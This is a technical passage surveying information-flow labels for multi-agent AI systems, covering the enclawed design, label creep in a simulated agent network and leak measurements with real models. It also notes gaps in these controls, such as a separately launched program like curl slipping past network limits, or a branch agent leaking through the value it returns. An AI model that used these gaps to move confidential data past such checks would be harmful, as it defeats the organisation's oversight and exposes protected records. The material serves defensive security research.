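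A label in enclawed has a rank ℓ, a set of categories C and a set of restrictions on release. (Metere calls the categories compartments.) Label a dominates label b when

ℓₐ ≥ ℓᵦ and C(b) ⊆ C(a)

Under the two Bell-LaPadula rules, permission to read or write then depends on dominance instead of inclusion. The restrictions on release are not in the formula, so they do not affect either decision.

When enclawed combines data, the result gets the higher rank and the union of the categories. For example, combining a payroll record of rank 3 and categories {payroll} with a legal file of rank 2 and categories {legal} gives rank 3 and {payroll, legal}. If an organisation leaves the categories empty, only the ranks count.

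Metere chose this model mainly because unauthorised disclosure is the greatest risk in the industries he has in mind. It also suits hospitals, banks and governments because they already sort information into tiers, and enclawed lets them use their own names for those tiers. The comparison is simple enough to verify formally, and plug-ins cannot override it. He rejected role-based access as the main rule because it does not account for the sensitivity of data. Protection against untrusted input could be added later as a separate rule, but for now enclawed only cleans up suspicious text before the language model reads it.

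The enclawed design assumes a single user with the organisation's highest applicable clearance. It has no identity system, so an organisation must connect one before enclawed can treat a payroll clerk differently from a travel clerk. The paper does not test several agents with different labels.

The evidence for enclawed is the 356 tests that come with it, 95 of which imitate attacks. All of them pass, in about one second. They check individual functions, such as whether enclawed detects a forged signature, and don't measure how often attacks on a working agent succeed or how often the agent completes its tasks. During development, the tests did uncover faults, including one that let a program add categories to a label that was supposed to be fixed. Metere corrected that fault before publication.

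The network limits do not cover a separate program that the assistant starts, such as `curl`. Metere therefore tells organisations to add controls in the operating system, including SELinux's ranked labels.

### What ranks alone cannot separate

*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses numbered levels without categories. An agent may have information of level i only if its own level is at least i. If a company gives payroll data and legal files level 3 because they are equally sensitive, the payroll agent and the legal agent both need level 3, and each qualifies for the other's data. As with military secrecy levels, giving the two sets of data different levels would still expose the lower-level set to the agent with the higher level.

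With enclawed's categories, the company can label the data (3, {payroll}) and (3, {legal}) so that neither agent can read the other's files. The company has to add the categories itself. The built-in ranks for financial firms place privileged legal advice above inside information about companies, so without categories, anyone cleared for the legal advice can also read the inside information.

AgentSafe offers some protection between levels. In one test with simulated personal data, 81% of attempts to extract information through other agents failed after five turns, compared with 34% without AgentSafe. After 50 turns, AgentSafe was stopping 55%.

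### A policy for the three agents

A company with a payroll agent, a travel agent and a coordinator could adopt the following illustrative policy, which nobody has tested on these systems.

1. The salary table has the label {payroll}, the bookings have {travel} and the office notice has { }. Any data without a label get {payroll, travel} until staff have labelled them.
2. The payroll agent has {payroll}, the travel agent has {travel} and the coordinator has both categories. Approved hotels and airlines have {travel}. All other outside addresses have { }.
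3. Everything an agent writes carries the categories of everything in its trajectory.
4. The system delivers data only to a recipient that holds all the categories on the data.
5. As an exception, a payroll clerk may approve the removal of "payroll" from a booking request that contains only a name, a destination and dates.
6. No agent may change a salary because of an outside e-mail unless a payroll clerk approves the change.

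Once the coordinator has read the salary table, its booking requests to the travel agent need the exception in rule 5.

| Part of the policy | SEAgent | SafeFlow | enclawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate categories (rules 1 and 2) | Only by naming individual tools | Yes, after the company adds labels | Yes |
| Categories follow the data (rule 3) | Through the graph | Yes | In the model, but untested between agents |
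| No salary data reach the travel agent (rule 4) | No, it checks only tool calls | Not by default, it holds back only tool actions | Yes, if each agent has its own label |
| Outside mail only to approved addresses (rule 4) | Yes | Yes | The strict version's threat model rules out all traffic to the public internet |
| Approved release (rule 5) | Can ask the user about a tool call | Yes, with a release rule | Needs a separate transfer system |
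| No salary changes because of outside mail (rule 6) | Yes | Yes, if it treats the change as a destructive write | Only by requiring approval for every change |

AgentSafe fails at the first row. SELinux can enforce the first two rules for files, and FIDES with reader sets can handle the third and fourth.

SEAgent's workaround is to forbid the route from each payroll tool to each tool that can send data out. With five payroll tools and eight sending tools, staff would have to list 40 routes, whereas categories would need 13 labels. Each new sending tool would add five more routes, and SEAgent would allow by default any route that staff forgot to list.

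SafeFlow comes closest to enforcing the whole policy, but the company would have to define payroll and travel labels and make SafeFlow hold back messages as well as tool actions. Otherwise the travel agent could receive a salary figure, and SafeFlow would act only when the agent tried to send it on. enclawed has the right labels, but its strict version would not let the travel agent write to a hotel.

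Rule 3 must also cover what agents store for later sessions. *Kairos* (2026) does this with a monitor outside the agent. Any location the agent writes to gets the combined labels of everything the agent has already read, including in earlier sessions.

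## A simulation of labelled agent networks: what travelling labels cost

When labels travel with messages, an agent takes on the categories of everything it receives and, without declassification, never loses any. Categories build up on agents and data until the system blocks most of what the agents try to do. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis* (2024), in which Siddiqui and colleagues proposed their narrower labels, calls this label creep and traces the term to a 2003 paper by Andrei Sabelfeld and Andrew Myers. A 2026 simulation estimates how far a company can limit label creep by changing how it arranges its agent network and divides tools among agents. Both changes help, but even the best network in the simulation does not prevent label creep.

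### How one hub spreads every category

Suppose the company has payroll and travel agents and adds a legal agent, labelled {legal}. The three agents exchange messages only through a hub, which starts with an empty label, { }. An agent may receive any message but must add the message's categories to its own label. As in FIDES, everything it writes then carries that whole label.

| Step | Message | Label on the message | Receiver's label afterwards |
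|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payroll agent to hub | {payroll} | {payroll} |
| 2 | Hub to travel agent | {payroll} | {payroll, travel} |
| 3 | Travel agent to hub | {payroll, travel} | {payroll, travel} |
| 4 | Hub to legal agent | {payroll, travel} | {payroll, travel, legal} |
| 5 | Legal agent to hub | {payroll, travel, legal} | {payroll, travel, legal} |
| 6 | Hub to payroll agent | {payroll, travel, legal} | {payroll, travel, legal} |
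| 7 | Hub to travel agent | {payroll, travel, legal} | {payroll, travel, legal} |

After seven messages, all four agents hold all three categories. If approved hotels are labelled {travel}, the travel agent cannot write to them from step 2 onward. From step 6, the payroll agent can no longer send salary payments to a bank labelled {payroll}. This happens even if none of the messages contains anything confidential. A question from the hub about the travel agent's workload would have had the same effect.

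The process eventually ends because the number of categories is finite. *APPA* includes a proof of this for labels that combine a set of permitted readers with a level of trust. With 100 possible readers and two trust levels, an agent's label can become more restrictive at most 101 times, by which point nobody is permitted to read what the agent writes.

If the payroll agent had written to the travel agent directly, the hub and the legal agent would have kept their original labels, but the travel agent would still have gained "payroll". A different network can therefore prevent some of the spread, but not the spread that comes from agents needing each other's data.

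### The simulated tasks and networks

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured both parts in simulated tasks. In most of their experiments, each task has 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The simulation draws these dependencies at random, about 18 per task, and gives each call to a randomly chosen agent. It marks some calls as sensitive. A sensitive call gives the agent that makes it a high-sensitivity label, and all other calls have a low one.

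When a call needs a result from another agent, the result travels along the shortest route through the network. Every agent on the route with a lower label than the sender's takes on the sender's label. Agents keep the higher label for the rest of the task, and nothing in the simulation can declassify data.

Gregory and colleagues compared ten network shapes:

- In a **mesh**, every agent has a direct link to every other.
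- In a **star**, all messages pass through an added orchestrator.
- In a **ring**, each agent has links to two neighbours.
- In a **hierarchy**, the agents work under two managers, who report to a supervisor.
- **Five random networks** have links drawn by chance.
- The **ideal network** differs from task to task and links only the agents that need each other's results.

The orchestrator, managers and supervisor pass on information but have no tools. The main runs used five agents with tools and simulated 10 million executions for each shape.

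The measure of loss is the share of tool calls that are sensitive or that an agent makes while it already has the high label:

loss = sensitive calls and calls made in a sensitive state / all calls

excess loss = loss on a given network − loss on the ideal network for the same task

For example, if four of a task's 20 calls are sensitive and agents make seven others while in a sensitive state, the loss is 11/20, or 55%. If the ideal network's loss is 50%, the excess is 5 percentage points, or one call in 20.

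The loss also depends on the order of the calls. Suppose an agent makes four calls, one of them sensitive, and receives no messages. If the sensitive call comes first, all four count towards the loss, but if it comes last, only one does. The simulation averages over many possible orders, so a company that schedules sensitive calls as late as possible could do better than these averages.

Gregory and colleagues use the loss as a stand-in for the share of calls that a real system would block, because a system is more likely to refuse calls in a sensitive state. But a payroll agent that looks up a second salary also adds to the loss, although no sensible policy would stop it.

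### Network shape and the number of links

Networks with more direct links lost less. Gregory and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the networks on two measures and equals −1 if the orders are exactly opposite. The correlation between density (the share of possible links that exist) and loss reached −0.96. Loss also rose with the average length of the shortest route between agents, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. These figures come from only nine networks, excluding the ideal one. Dense networks also tend to have short routes, so the correlations cannot separate the two effects.

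The next table gives the excess loss for five agents and four sensitive calls. Gregory and colleagues also count the links in each network as a rough measure of the security burden, since someone has to monitor each link and attackers may be able to use it. The link counts here follow from the shape of each network, where n is the number of agents that have tools.

| Shape | Excess loss | Number of links | With 5 agents | With 20 agents |
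|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | About 0 points | n(n − 1)/2 | 10 | 190 |
| Ring | About 3 points | n | 5 | 20 |
| Hierarchy | About 4 points | n + 2 | 7 | 22 |
| Star | About 5 points | n | 5 | 20 |

The star, the usual arrangement for an orchestrator, has the largest excess. That excess is five points, or only one call in 20, so most of the loss comes from the task itself. In runs with one sensitive call, the excess on networks other than the mesh grew as tasks went from four calls to 20.

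The hierarchy does slightly better than the star although it is less dense. Counting the routing agents, the hierarchy has 7 of 28 possible links and the star has 5 of 15. The hierarchy probably does better because two agents under the same manager can exchange results without involving the supervisor or the other manager, while every exchange in a star passes through the hub.

Gregory and colleagues suggest a random network as a compromise between the mesh and the sparser shapes. In their example, each link had a 30% chance of existing, which on average means 70% fewer links than a mesh. With five agents, a 70% reduction would leave three links, but connecting them all takes at least four. The network they tested had seven of the ten possible links, 30% fewer than a mesh. With 20 agents, a 30% chance gives about 57 links instead of 190, so the suggestion becomes more realistic.

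The number of links is a better guide to the work involved when people write a rule or review a log for each link. If the same software checks every message, the number of messages probably matters more.

### More agents and grouped tools

Gregory and colleagues then increased the number of agents from five to 20, with ten sensitive calls per task. The loss fell because the same 20 calls were spread over more agents. Each agent made one call on average instead of four, so a sensitive call had fewer later calls to affect.

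In the star, ring and hierarchy, however, the excess mostly rose. In the ring, for example, it rose because the longest route between two agents grows from two links to ten, and every agent along the way picks up the label. The mesh avoids this, but it needs 19 times as many links for 20 agents as for five.

Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also lowered the loss on every network shape. Suppose five agents make four calls each, four of the 20 calls are sensitive, and the agents exchange no messages. If four different agents each start with a sensitive call, 16 calls count towards the loss, compared with only four if one agent makes all the sensitive calls. A company could, for example, give its financial tools only to a dedicated banking agent.

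Grouping the tools reduced the loss on the star, ring and hierarchy, but it reduced the loss on the ideal network by more, so the excess on those three networks increased. The results of sensitive tools still have to leave the agents that hold those tools, and on a sparse network they pass through other agents on the way.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that network design cannot replace declassification, because tasks on the ideal network also suffer losses. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that label creep can make agents unusable unless someone devises safe, automated rules for declassification.

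### Analysis: several unranked categories

The simulation has only two labels, one ranked above the other. It doesn't test unranked categories, so this section's comparison with them is analysis.

With two ranked labels, an agent that already has the high label cannot lose any more abilities. The payroll, travel and legal agents would all be labelled highly sensitive from the start, and the hub would be too after the first message. The simulation would record no change after that. With categories, however, the travel agent loses its ability to write to hotels and the payroll agent loses its ability to pay the bank.

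| Event | Two ranked labels | Unranked categories |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll agent reads one salary and then updates another | The update counts as loss | No loss, because the labels match |
| Payroll agent writes to the travel agent, and both handle sensitive data | No change | Travel agent gains "payroll" and can no longer write to hotels |
| Hub with payroll data receives a legal file | No change | Hub gains "legal" and can no longer write to the payroll agent without adding to its label |
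| Company gives its payroll and legal tools to one agent | Loss falls | Two compartments become one |

The simulation therefore overstates how much labels disrupt work within one department and understates how much they disrupt work between departments. A measure designed for categories would count a call as lost only if the agent's label contains a category that the destination lacks.

Categories would also build up more gradually. A single sensitive message gives a hub the higher of two ranked labels. With k equally common categories, a hub that relays r messages, each with one category chosen at random, collects on average

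k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)ʳ)

With ten categories, a hub's label would contain an average of about 4.1 categories after five messages and 8.8 after 20. A hub that restarts with an empty trajectory after every few messages would therefore keep a much shorter label than one that runs all day. After a single message, a hub can still reply within that message's compartment.

The advice on grouping tools should also change. The company should group them by category rather than sensitivity, because an agent with all the sensitive tools would put every category on everything it writes. It could lay out the network by category too. With 20 agents in four departments of five, connecting every pair within each department takes 4 × 10 = 40 links, compared with 190 to connect every pair in the company. The few links between departments are then natural places for declassification, and staff can watch them closely.

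### Measurements with real models

Gregory and colleagues did not run a language model, and they left real agent workloads to future work. Their random tasks may also involve more exchanges between agents than a company's tasks would, because a company usually gives an agent tools that belong together. Each of the tests with real models covers part of the question.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) studied how network shape affects leaks by running agents through 485 scenarios without attacks, in networks of two to ten agents. In the larger networks, protected data reached agents that the two-agent network did not have, at rates of up to 52.2%. (That rate was necessarily 0% in the two-agent network.) The overall leak rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across network shapes, but the choice of software framework made a 150-fold difference to leaks on the same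 shape. A simulation in which all agents behave alike cannot capture this difference between frameworks.

They also compared two filters, and the results support using labels that distinguish between recipients. One filter removed every protected value it detected, while the other, RECONS, removed a value only if the recipient was not authorised to receive it. The two filters let through similar shares of the unauthorised disclosures (28.3% and 29.25% respectively), but RECONS preserved 94.1% of the permitted ones, while the blanket filter preserved 20.5%.

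In tests of FIDES on AgentDojo, the effect of label checks on task completion depended heavily on what each tool accepts. The checks sharply reduced the number of tasks an ordinary agent completed in three of the four settings, but not in travel. Costa and colleagues explain that many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaves, and none did. A task can therefore have a high loss, in Gregory and colleagues' terms, and still succeed.

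Labels can also reduce the number of approvals needed where a person would otherwise approve every consequential action. With the model o3-mini, Kolluri and colleagues counted an average of 48.2 approvals across AgentDojo for an agent without labels, 32.4 for the same agent with plain label tracking, and 18.8 for FIDES. The agent with plain label tracking completed as many tasks as the one without labels.

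These tests involve one agent at a time, but FIDES also interfered with harmless tasks in the Oracle team's test with three agents.

*APPA* provides the closest look at label creep over long tasks. Its developers wrote 20 office scenarios in which restrictions accumulate from step to step. With GPT-5.6 Luna, their system completed 176 of 200 runs (88%), and no attack succeeded. It relies on two ways around a blocked action:

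- **Temporary branches.** The agent starts a copy of itself to read restricted data. The copy takes on the label and returns only a value of a fixed form, such as a number or a choice from a list. If the company's policy accepts that value, the original agent keeps its label.
- **Recovery plans.** When a check fails, the software lists the steps that would make the action permissible, such as approval for that one call.

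Without branches, the completion rate fell to 56.5%, and without recovery plans it fell to 35.0%. Strict labels alone would have prevented much of the work. Both methods depend on people deciding in advance what may pass, because a compromised branch can still return a false value or leak a little of what it read through the value it chooses.

Other designs slow label creep by accepting some risk of error. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, labels each item in an agent's memory separately, because one untrusted web excerpt would otherwise restrict the whole session. An attacker who blurs the boundary between two items could leave one of them with too few labels, so the operating system also limits what the agent may do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source.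 An output with only a trace of payroll data could then go to the travel agent, if the company trusts the estimate and sets a limit on how much may be shared.
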